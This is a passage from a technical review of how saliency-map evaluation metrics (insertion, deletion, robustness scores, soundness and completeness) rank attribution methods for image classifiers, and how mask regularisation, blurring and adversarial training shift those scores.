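Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a stronger conflict between insertion and deletion. They tested six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with three networks: an ordinary ResNet18, a ResNet18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as probability distributions. They replaced up to 45% of the pixels with the mean colour, or restored up to 45% from it, in steps of 5%, and recorded the network's accuracy instead of the class score.

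| Network | Deletion, best first | Insertion, best first | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × image, guided backpropagation, plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, gradient × image, integrated gradients | −0.83 |
| Trained on noise | Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × image, Grad-CAM, plain gradient | Grad-CAM, plain gradient, gradient × image, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients | −0.89 |
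| Bayesian | Integrated gradients, plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, gradient × image, Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, gradient × image, plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | −0.71 |

Nielsen and colleagues add that a 2022 study by Nourelahi and others found the same reversal. They conclude that the two scores may measure different things, or may not measure anything useful, and they attribute this to the unfamiliar images that both tests create.

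The comparison again covers only six methods, and the insertion ranking is weaker than it looks because only Grad-CAM beat a random ranking on insertion. The other five methods are ranked against each other even though none did better than chance. Grad-CAM was also the only method that did worse than random on deletion.

Grad-CAM's results on insertion and deletion could both come from the smoothness of its maps, even if the maps do not mark the right pixels. Smoothness would help on insertion because restoring a connected patch gives the network a more recognisable piece of the photograph than restoring scattered pixels. It would hurt on deletion because removing a connected patch leaves the rest of the photograph intact, whereas removing scattered pixels damages all of it. This is only a possible explanation, because Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer,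 where the maps are much finer than usual.

Their own score, EvalAttAI, replaces no pixels. It adds a scaled-down copy of the saliency map to the image again and again:

x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1 × a

Here a is the map and s is the step number. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the map. EvalAttAI put the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in the first two places with all three networks. Its ranking of the other methods also varied less between networks than the insertion and deletion rankings did, and it was identical for the noise-trained and Bayesian networks. EvalAttAI gave a third order, whose correlation with the deletion ranking was 0.43, −0.14 and 0.37 for the three networks, and with the insertion ranking −0.09, −0.03 and −0.31.

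The plain gradient's steadiness is poor evidence of its quality, because it wins almost by design. For a small step, the loss changes by about 0.1 times the sum of a_i × ∂L/∂x_i over the pixels. Among maps of the same size, the one pointing along the gradient of the loss makes this sum largest. A map pointing along the gradient of the class score would have to be subtracted, because adding it raises the class score. The formula also doesn't rescale the maps, so a method that produces larger values changes the image more. Nielsen and colleagues had assumed from the start that the plain gradient would be the most faithful map, because it works directly on the trained model.

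The test in which Nieradzik and colleagues undo a small perturbation has the same bias. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient also ranked first in that test, but this does not independently confirm that the gradient is faithful.

### Larger studies of agreement

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, compared metrics on eight datasets, with 14 attribution methods and 256 correctly classified images per dataset. For each method, they computed the Spearman correlation between two metrics' scores for its maps, then averaged the correlations over the methods. Most correlations between different metrics were low.

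Versions of the same metric that differed only in how they replaced pixels agreed better. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with mean colour, blur and noise had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. Insertion scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.89, with the lowest between mean colour and noise. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different replacements mostly give redundant information, and recommend choosing one in advance. But their correlations were computed across images, so they don't show whether the replacements rank saliency methods in the same order. Two replacements can give good scores to maps of the same images and still rank two methods differently, and other studies have found such changes in ranking when they changed the reference value.

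Gevaert and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Alpha was low for most metrics. It was highest on small greyscale images, and insertion was among the least consistent metrics on nearly every dataset. A ranking averaged over 100 photographs can therefore hide a lot of disagreement between photographs.

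Rankings also differed between datasets. DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over many references and needs more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs for most metrics. On MNIST, it did worse than DeepLIFT on most images for almost all metrics.

Minimal Subset Deletion, one of the metrics in the study, resembles a robustness score because it counts how many of the top pixels must be replaced before the predicted class changes. In the linear example with a black reference, the ranking 1, 2, 3 needs one replacement, since replacing pixel 1 lowers g from 13 to −2. The ranking 3, 2, 1 needs all three. Minimal Subset Deletion therefore agrees with deletion and disagrees with the robustness scores. In this example, the two families differ because they change the pixels in different ways, not because one records a class score and the other a changed prediction.

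Stassin and colleagues found similarly weak agreement in 2023 when they compared 14 metrics, six of which measured faithfulness. No pair of the six was significantly correlated on every combination of dataset and network. Kendall's tau between pixel deletion and patch deletion was 0.79 on CIFAR-10, but the two were not significantly correlated on ImageNet. Correlations also changed with the reference value. Between pixel deletion and a metric that checks whether the class score keeps rising as pixels are added, tau was −0.67 with white and −0.01 with uniform values. However, the study ranked only 12 maps and corrected for testing many pairs, so its tests would often have missed moderate agreement.

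Neither of these two larger studies includes Robustness-Sr or Robustness-S̄r, and the "robustness metrics" in the study by Stassin and colleagues measure stability. A December 2025 comparison by Kiourti and colleagues includes Robustness-Sr, fidelity and two measures of stability, but not insertion or deletion. The attack used to compute Robustness-Sr was so slow that they had to reduce the number of samples for the computation to finish within hours, and they could not use it at all on chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels.

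Kiourti and colleagues found that Robustness-Sr was much lower for well-trained classifiers than for badly trained ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They object that the score depends on the classifier's resistance to attack. This is a good reason not to compare Robustness-Sr between classifiers, but a shift that affects every saliency method equally doesn't change how the methods rank. The objection also assumes that Robustness-Sr is meant to measure a map's stability, but its purpose is to measure whether the marked pixels are necessary for the prediction.

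The 2026 papers on new attribution methods mostly add more removal tests. *Learn to Rank* removes the most or the least important regions, replacing them with black, the mean colour or a blur, and tracks the classifier's accuracy averaged over the three replacements. Møller and colleagues mention a measure based on the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, but they score faithfulness with insertion and deletion. The tables from 2020 and 2022 therefore remain the main direct evidence on how the rankings from robustness scores compare with those from insertion and deletion.

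### When the rankings should agree

For a linear classifier, the best deletion ranking orders the pixels by w_i × (x_i − r_i), and the best robustness ranking orders them by the absolute value of w_i. The two rankings are the same if every pixel is equally far from its reference value and every replacement lowers the class score. In the earlier example, a reference of (4, 0, −1) is exactly 1 below the image at each pixel. Replacing pixels 1, 2 and 3 lowers g by 3, 4 and 12 respectively, so deletion ranks them in the order 3, 2, 1, as the robustness scores do. A single fixed colour can't be equally far from every pixel of an ordinary photograph, because some parts will be closer to that colour than others.

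For deep networks, a second condition is that the classifier must respond to the full replacement in much the same way as it responds to a small perturbation. This is more likely when the replacement is a weak blur rather than black, and when the test changes few pixels at a time. Only a replacement smaller than the true Robustness-S̄r is guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged.

Insertion and deletion should agree when they use the same reference value and the pixels contribute to the class score independently. Agreement also depends on which maps are compared. Stassin and colleagues advise using the faithfulness metrics to compare methods with similar maps, such as only gradient methods or only Grad-CAM variants. This keeps the result from depending on whether a map highlights scattered pixels or broad regions. Leaving out any method that optimises one of the scores also helps, as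 the MNIST correlations with and without Greedy-AS show.

A high correlation between two scores can still be of little use to someone choosing a method. Suppose two scores are used to rank six methods, three good and three bad. The good methods take the top three places on both scores, but in opposite orders (1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1), and the bad methods are in the same order on both. The Spearman correlation is 0.77, although the best method on one score is third on the other.

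## Choosing the regularisation inside an explanation method

In the 2020 comparison by Hsieh and colleagues, mask optimisation came third of nine methods on insertion and last on deletion. Its masks are smooth by design, which could help its insertion score and hurt its deletion score. The user controls the smoothness by setting the strength of several penalties, so a method's score may partly reflect those settings.

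### The mask objective, term by term

Mask optimisation looks for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal makes the class score collapse. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search over a grid of numbers d_i between 0 and 1, where d_i is the share of cell i that the mask removes:

minimise E[f(x with D removed)] + λ₁ Σ d_i + λ₂ Σ |d_i − d_j|^β

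Here f is the probability of the class, D is the grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, and the last sum runs over neighbouring cells i and j. The finished grid is the saliency map. Fong and Vedaldi write the formula with m = 1 − d, so their mask is 1 where a pixel stays.

The first term favours any mask that lowers the class probability. E averages over random shifts of up to three pixels between the mask and the photograph, so a mask that works only in one exact position has little effect on this term.

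The area term adds λ₁ to the loss for every removed cell. With the default λ₁ of 0.0001, and ignoring the TV term, removing one more cell reduces the loss if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001. The mask spreads into background that hardly affects the probability if λ₁ is too small, and shrinks to the few cells with the most effect, or to nothing, if λ₁ is too large.

The TV term penalises differences between neighbouring values. Its default exponent β is 3, so a sudden edge gets a much larger penalty than a gradual one. A jump from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of 1, while four steps of 0.25 add 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06. The marked regions therefore get soft edges. With an exponent of 1, which is ordinary total variation, the two penalties would be equal.

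The coarse grid limits the mask's detail regardless of the penalties. For the GoogLeNet network, the grid has 28 × 28 cells, each eight pixels wide, and the method also blurs the mask after enlarging it.

Too little regularisation produces mask artefacts. When Fong and Vedaldi made both penalties ten times weaker than the default, their mask for a photograph of a cup added swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the photograph. For another photograph, they kept the default penalty weights but replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of a blur. That mask left a pole intact and added sharp shapes to the sky, so a weight that suits one replacement may be too weak for another.

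Too much regularisation merges or erases separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a row of 40 pixels has two important patches near its middle, each two pixels wide, with one irrelevant pixel between them. Removing either patch lowers the class score by 0.3. Let λ₁ be 0.02, let β be 1, and let each pixel be either kept or removed. Marking the two patches separately adds a penalty of 4 × 0.02 for the area and 4λ₂ for the edges. Marking one block that includes the gap adds 5 × 0.02 for the area and 2λ₂ for the edges. For the same classifier, the best mask therefore shows two patches if λ₂ is below 0.01, one block if it is between 0.01 and 0.25, and nothing if it is above 0.25.

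Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their maps failed on very small objects, and they blamed the area and TV penalties. A later version of the method replaces the area penalty with a constraint, so the user sets the mask's size as a percentage of the image. This leaves one fewer weight to tune, but *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes the resulting masks as extremely smooth.

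### A mask that turns a bird into a frog

A mask can produce strong evidence for a class that the classifier rejects. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a CIFAR-10 photograph to which a network gave a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". They optimised one mask for each label, with a TV penalty, and computed its insertion score for that label, using grey as the reference value. The "bird" mask scored 0.90 and the "frog" mask scored 0.71. The photograph shows no frog, so the positions of the grey pixels must have contributed to the prediction. The TV penalty evidently did not prevent this.

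Ordinary insertion would not reveal the problem, because it considers only the predicted class. Gupta and colleagues therefore borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Let f(a) be the probability that the classifier gives label a on the full image, and g(a) the insertion score of the map that the method makes for a. Then

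Completeness(a) = min{ max(g(a), ε₁) / f(a), 1 }

Soundness(a) = min{ max(f(a), ε₂) / g(a), 1 }

The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with tiny probabilities. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest value across the labels, then average across the images. Both scores should be close to 1.

The classifier assigns one of their ImageNet photographs a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a TV weight of 0.001, the masks for these two labels have insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness is perfect for both, but soundness for "desktop computer" is only 0.13/0.29, or about 0.45. With a weight of 0.01, the insertion scores are 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness for "desk" falls to 0.97, and soundness for "desktop computer" rises to almost 0.9.

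Soundness depends heavily on the threshold ε₂. The frog mask would have a soundness of 0.001/0.71 = 0.0014 with the threshold that Gupta and colleagues use for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 0.14 with the threshold of 0.1 in their appendix. Soundness values from the two sets of tests are therefore not comparable.

A method can also score well on soundness without being good. One method in the comparison makes a mask for the top label and returns the same mask for every other label, so it never produces a mask designed to justify a wrong one. It tied for the best soundness, 0.84, while a random map scored 0.69. Gupta and colleagues suggest also checking completeness for the less likely labels, which exposes methods that don't make masks specifically for them.

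A low soundness score can also be undeserved. Suppose a photograph contains an elephant and a zebra, and the classifier gives almost all the probability to "elephant". A mask that isolates the zebra will raise the probability of "zebra" and lower the soundness score, even though the zebra is there. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to handle images with several correct labels.

### Why smoothness helps in a linear model

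Suppose a linear classifier adds up six contributions, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1, and predicts class A if the total is positive. The total is 6, so it predicts A. The mask 0 1 0 1 0 1 keeps only the three negative contributions, which total −3 and support class B. Its total variation is 5. If the mask has to keep a single unbroken run, its total variation is at most 2. Any run of two or more contributions has a positive total, so it supports A.

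Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let the image and the weights each have a Euclidean norm of 1, with no single entry much larger than the rest, and let γ be the margin by which the classifier is right. Shuffle the d features at random. Then each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- Some run with a length of order (1/γ²) log(1/δ) supports the predicted class.
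- No run with a length of order (1/γ²) log(d/δ) supports the other class.

After shuffling, a run is a random sample of the contributions. The contributions have a positive average, so a long enough run rarely has a negative total. The second length is greater because the statement must hold for every run at once.

The theorem gives only limited support to smooth saliency maps. The proof of the first statement works for any run chosen in advance, so nearly every run of that length passes, whether or not it contains the most influential features. The result also depends on the shuffling. In a real photograph, the pixels that support another class may lie next to each other, as the zebra's do, and a smooth mask can then select them.

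### What happens to the scores without the TV penalty

For their experiments, Gupta and colleagues used a mask objective that looks for pixels to keep. It fills the rest with pixels from randomly chosen training images and raises the probability of the label, with penalties on area and total variation. The appendix compares masks made with and without TV for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The completeness and soundness values below are for masks at full resolution:

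| Score | TV weight 0.01 | No TV penalty | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, grey reference (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Insertion, blurred reference (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Completeness (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.97 | – |
| Soundness (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |

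The 2017 saliency metric crops the image to the smallest box around the strongest part of the map, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If the crop covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier assigns probability p to the class, the metric is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p).

Removing the TV penalty improves both insertion scores and completeness but worsens everything else. One explanation is that artefacts inflate the insertion score and the penalty prevents this. The two insertion rows support this explanation. The unregularised mask leads by 0.25 with a grey reference but by only 0.06 with a blurred one, which has no hard edges that could form patterns in the masked image. If the mask led only because it selected better evidence, its lead should have shrunk less. The support is weaker on smaller images, where the lead shrinks only from 0.09 to 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.14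 to 0.11 on CIFAR-100.

The rival explanation is that TV imposes a human preference for smooth shapes and discards evidence the network uses. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls the TV penalty, the coarse grid and the random shifts key to visually compelling explanations, which is a claim about plausibility. Gupta and colleagues concede that what a person sees as an artefact may be relevant to the network. They describe the loss of completeness as slight, but here it is 0.21.

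The saliency metric can't show whether the regularised or the unregularised mask is better, because it favours compact masks regardless of what the network used. Scattered pixels need a box almost as large as the image, which is presumably why the unregularised mask scores 0.32, the same as a random map. Deletion is no more helpful, since the regularised mask only matches the random map. On CIFAR-100, removing the TV penalty even improved deletion, from 0.17 to 0.10.

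Soundness is better evidence, but some of its rise may come from the penalty making the search harder for every label, right or wrong. The random map scores 0.69 for soundness on Imagenette, higher than the 0.65 for Gupta and colleagues' method with a weak penalty. On ImageNet, artefacts probably explain most of the lead with a grey reference. That justifies using some regularisation, but it doesn't show that 0.01 is the right amount or that the regularised mask includes everything the network used.

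### Blurring a finished map

Blurring a saliency map after computing it adds no information about the classifier, but it changes the scores. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the network VGG-19. They make a map by searching for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

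M is the lead of the predicted class over the next best class, and T is a target below zero, so the first term pushes the image into another class. C_l is the output of layer l of the network, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. The map is the squared size of the change at each pixel, blurred with a standard deviation of σ pixels:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
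|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| σ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| σ = 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| σ = 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Control without the classifier | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Each increase in blur improves insertion and worsens deletion, although most of the gain on insertion comes from the first pixel of blur. An author who reports only one score could therefore choose the blur that improves it. The control map is the difference between the photograph and a blurred copy, so it contains no information about the network, yet it scores higher on insertion than the unblurred map.

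The layer penalty in the middle of the formula is also regularisation, but it has a different effect. Without it, the unblurred map scores 0.10 on deletion and 0.42 on insertion, so the penalty improves both scores. It discourages perturbations that cause large changes inside the network, whereas blurring changes only the shape of the map. These scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Elliott and colleagues chose the layers that gave the largest gap between insertion and deletion on 500 images.

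### How far other settings move the maps

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied one setting at a time in several attribution methods, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs. For mask optimisation, they varied the radius of the blur that replaces removed pixels, the number of optimisation steps and the random seed. A larger radius made the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 noisier and sparser. Stopping after 10, 150, 300 or 450 steps gave very different maps.

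They then averaged the insertion score over all the photographs for each setting and measured how much that average varied. Changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much variation as changing the seed, and changing the number of steps caused 74 times as much. The seed still changed individual maps, but an average over a dataset can hide such changes because some maps may improve while others get worse.

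The number of steps acts as regularisation because stopping early keeps the mask close to its starting point. Fong and Vedaldi start from a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough that blurring it causes 99% of the drop in class score that blurring the whole image would cause. Bansal and colleagues warn that this biases the result strongly towards one kind of explanation. The bias may also raise the insertion score, since a fixed blob in the centre scored 0.74 in the Imagenette tests by Gupta and colleagues, the same as their own method.

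Gupta and colleagues attribute the blob's success to objects being in the middle of most photographs. When they cropped the photographs to a random corner, the blob's insertion score fell to 0.62. But their method's score fell almost as much, to 0.64, and a random map's score fell from 0.45 to 0.35. Part of the blob's advantage may therefore come from its smooth shape, although a corner crop still includes the middle of the original photograph.

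Other methods have settings with a similar effect. In occlusion, the size of the sliding patch limits the detail of the map. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced a blank map because none hid enough of the ball. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch size and eventually became larger than the ball.

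In SmoothGrad, the number of noisy copies controls the smoothness. As Bansal and colleagues increased this number, the maps for a ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient map of another ResNet-50, one trained to resist perturbations. Smoothing can therefore hide differences between classifiers that a viewer would want to see.

### Worse than random on deletion

The poor results of mask optimisation in the tables by Hsieh and colleagues are hard to explain, because the method searches for pixels whose removal lowers the class score. On ImageNet, its insertion score was 135.98, compared with 31.73 for a random ranking. On the two metrics where lower is better, it scored 615.13 against 314.82 for deletion and 158.01 against 56.11 for Robustness-Sr. An attack on the pixels it ranked highest therefore needed a perturbation almost three times as large as an attack on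 random pixels.

Mask optimisation did better than the random ranking on insertion and worse on deletion with all six reference values that Hsieh and colleagues tried, so the choice of reference value doesn't explain the difference.

Smoothing is one possible cause, though Hsieh and colleagues did not isolate it. A smooth mask selects a connected patch, which could improve the insertion score and worsen the deletion score in the same way as Grad-CAM's smooth maps. An attack confined to a patch also can't change features elsewhere in the image. The centred blob on Imagenette fits this explanation. It doesn't depend on the classifier, yet it has a good insertion score of 0.74 and a deletion score of 0.66, which is worse than the random map's 0.45.

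Alternatively, the ranking may have been reversed. In Fong and Vedaldi's notation, the mask m is 1 where a pixel is kept, so sorting by m instead of 1 − m would put the background first. Deleting the background would leave the class score high, and attacking only the background would take a large perturbation, which matches the results. However, a reversed map should do badly on insertion, unless large patches of background raise the class score more than scattered pixels do. Re-running the test with both m and 1 − m would settle this.

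Gupta and colleagues tested a slightly different implementation of the same method. On Imagenette, it again beat the random map on insertion, scoring 0.59 against 0.45, and lost on deletion, scoring 0.58. On the corner crops it beat the random map on both metrics, with a deletion score of 0.15 against 0.35. Smoothness alone can't explain why changing the crop had such a large effect. Ties between pixels may also have been a problem, since Gupta and colleagues found odd lines in some masks where many pixels had reached the maximum value and the sorting routine determined their order.

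### Sparsity penalties on gradient maps

A penalty can also make a gradient map sparse instead of smooth. MoreauGrad (2023) looks for the change δ to the image that minimises

f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖² / (2ρ) + η Σ |δ_i|

where f is the class score, and uses −δ/ρ as the map. The number ρ controls how far the search can move from the image. Without the last term, the map is the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. The last term is the sparsity penalty, and it sets small values to exactly zero. A variant penalises groups of pixels together, so that whole blocks drop out of the map.

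For a linear classifier with weights of 3, 4 and 12, the map without the penalty is 3, 4, 12. The penalty moves each value towards zero by η, stopping at zero, so η = 3.5 gives 0, 0.5, 8.5 and η = 5 gives 0, 0, 7. With η = 3.5, the map looks much sparser, but the order of the pixels is unchanged, so insertion, deletion and both robustness scores stay the same. With η = 5, the first two pixels tie, and their order depends on the sorting routine.

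Users therefore cannot rely on these scores to decide how sparse the map should be. Scores that use the map's values, such as Deletion Correlation, do change with the penalty. In a deep network, the penalty can also change the order of the remaining pixels, because it changes where the search ends.

### Smooth maps and vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Møller and colleagues suggest that a preference for connected regions may suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but hamper explanations of ViT and ConvNeXt, which begin by cutting the image into patches. On a photograph of a dog, the maps from RISE and Grad-CAM++ were round and blurry, while those from Ra-NEM followed the animal more closely. RISE's combined score (insertion minus deletion) was indeed much lower on ViT and ConvNeXt than on VGG16 and ResNet50.

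Smoothness seems to be only part of the cause. They also measured the share of pixels that had to be replaced, in the map's order, before the prediction changed. Between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, this share rose from 24% to 44% for RISE and from 31% to 53% for integrated gradients, whose maps are not smooth. For Ra-NEM, it was 17% on ResNet50 and 21% on ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt may be harder to explain with either kind of map, or better at recognising photographs with missing pixels.

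Coarse regions do not always lower scores on transformers either. In the 2026 tests in *Learn to Rank*, TIS, which removes groups of image patches, got the best score without extra tuning on a vision transformer. Regions that line up with the network's own patches may work better than round blobs, but neither study compared the two directly.

Møller and colleagues also applied FORgrad, a filter that removes fine-grained noise from gradient maps. It raised the combined score of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407 and that of the plain gradient from 0.294 to 0.308. They label these as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered scores match the averages over all four classifiers in their main table, so it is unclear whether the filter helps on transformers.

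### Sweeping the regularisation strength

A sweep over several strengths shows how much of a method's score depends on its regularisation. For the TV weight of a mask, it could run as follows:

1. Set some images aside for the final test and use the others for tuning. Fix the classifier, the replacement and the starting mask, and run every search until the objective stops falling.
2. Hold the masked area constant and vary only the TV weight. Start with zero and increase it by factors of about ten, with smaller steps where the maps change most.
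3. At each strength, make maps with several random seeds, both for the predicted class and for a class that the classifier rejects.
4. Compute insertion and deletion with a hard-edged reference and a blurred one, along with completeness and soundness. Add the robustness scores if time allows.
5. Score a random map, a centred blob and a blurred random map in the same way.
6. Check the masks for artefacts. Blur each mask, round it to zeros and ones, and apply it with a different replacement. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 5,000 photographs, and the class score still fell quickly with constant colour, noise and blur. Masks for keeping pixels can also go on an unrelated photograph. If the class score rises there, the shape of the mask is responsible.

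A stronger penalty is probably removing artefacts if soundness rises and the insertion score falls with a grey baseline but hardly changes with a blurred one. It is probably removing evidence if both insertion scores fall and separate marked regions merge or disappear. If insertion improves while deletion gets worse, comparison with the blurred random map shows how much of the shift comes from smoothness alone.

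Soundness can't choose the strength by itself. Gupta and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind with a grey reference and a fixed area penalty:

| TV weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, completeness | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, soundness | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, completeness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, soundness | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

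Soundness is still rising at the strongest penalty, so maximising it would mean adding ever more smoothness. Maximising completeness, or the insertion score on which it is based, would mean using no penalty. The weakest penalty whose masks pass the artefact checks is easier to defend. The scores for that penalty and for neighbouring strengths should then be reported on the images set aside in the first step. If the method beats its rivals only within a narrow range of strengths, its rank depends on the setting, and the rivals should be tuned just as much.

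A weight chosen for one image size doesn't carry over to another. Doubling the width and height of a photograph quadruples the number of pixels inside an object but only doubles the length of its outline. If the penalties are sums over pixels, the area term doubles relative to the TV term, so the sweep has to be repeated.

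## Scoring maps of classifiers trained to be smooth or robust

Researchers can regularise a classifier during training to make its gradients sparser or smoother, then apply an ordinary attribution method. The resulting maps often look much cleaner. But unlike a penalty on the saliency map, this training changes the classifier, so the scores can change even if the maps are no better.

### How adversarial training makes gradients sparser

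Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed copy that an attack has made as hard as possible to classify. If the attack may change each pixel by at most ε, and ε is small, the loss on the perturbed copy is approximately

L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

because the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example with weights of 3, 4 and 12, this attack lowers g by 19ε. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like an L1 penalty on the gradient, which pushes small values towards zero.

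Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, derive this result and extend it to other penalties. Limiting the perturbation patch by patch makes whole patches drop out of the map. The elastic net version adds a penalty on the squared gradient. They tested these versions on Imagenette with EfficientNet. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 100% if one pixel has all the importance. For their other measure, DiffROAR, they trained new networks on images missing either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels and compared the networks' accuracy. A higher DiffROAR value is better.

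| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| L1 version, ε = 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| L1 version, ε = 0.05 | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| L1 version, ε = 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |

Sparsity keeps rising with ε, but DiffROAR is highest at the weakest setting. The L1 approximation also doesn't fully explain the results, because the maps stayed unstructured when Gong and colleagues added the gradient penalty directly to ordinary training, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising that objective.

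Adversarial training doesn't always produce clean maps. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports noisy maps for an adversarially trained ResNet on LISA, a traffic sign dataset. Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, gave sparser maps on the same dataset.

### A clean map of a different classifier

Gong and colleagues argue that making a finished map sparser reduces its fidelity, whereas their approach does not. In their 2024 test, sparsifying the plain gradient map reduced its fidelity by 36% after 100 removal steps, compared with the original map on the same network. Their method avoids this loss by definition, because its map is the plain gradient of a newly trained network. The result therefore doesn't show that the map is faithful to the old network.

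In their experiment with bird photographs, they changed the training so that the gradient became weaker where bird experts had not looked and stronger where the experts had. The overlap between the top 5% of the map and the top 5% of the experts' gaze rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. The improved overlap does not show what the original network used.

A network's maps can also change while its predictions stay nearly the same. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) set out to remove a checkerboard pattern from maps computed in hidden layers. The pattern comes from convolutions that shrink the image by moving their grid of weights two pixels at a time, so neighbouring pixels are multiplied by different weights. For example, with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, three pixels in each block of four get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets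 −1.

They tried three remedies. The surrogate replaces these convolutions, except the first, with smoother layers trained to give the same outputs. The backward hook averages shifted copies of the gradient and doesn't change the predictions. The forward hook averages the results for shifted inputs, which also changes the predictions. The table shows the changes for DeepLIFT maps relative to the original network. The reductions in total variation include results for a tumour classifier, while the insertion and deletion results cover only the ImageNet networks.

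| Remedy | Total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score | Accuracy of ResNet34 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% | 73.12 |
| Backward hook | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% | 73.29 (unchanged) |
| Forward hook | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% | 53.25 |

Both scores get worse as the maps get smoother. Even the surrogate, whose accuracy is within 0.2 points of the original's, has a clearly worse deletion score. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because its convolutions weight some pixels more than others, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard correctly described the original network. An evaluator could test whether the surrogate's map also explains the original network by running the insertion and deletion curves for that map on the original.

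### Why raw scores favour one classifier or the other

Robust classifiers are often less confident, which can lower the insertion and deletion areas even when a map ranks the features correctly. For example, halving every output of the additive model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 leaves the correct ranking unchanged but halves both areas.

Robust classifiers also need larger perturbations. Take the linear classifier with weights of 3, 4 and 12 and a margin of 13, and a second one with weights of 1.5, 2 and 6 and the same margin. A map that marks pixel 3 is the best choice for both, but every minimum perturbation is twice as large for the second. These are the scores for both pairs:

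| Classifier | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.08 | 2.60 |
| Less confident or more robust | 0.313 | 0.188 | 2.17 | 5.20 |

The second classifier's maps score better on deletion and Robustness-S̄r, while the first's score better on insertion and Robustness-Sr, even though the maps are equally good. The two effects are separate. For example, halving all of a classifier's raw scores lowers its confidence but doesn't change the robustness scores, because the prediction still changes at the same points.

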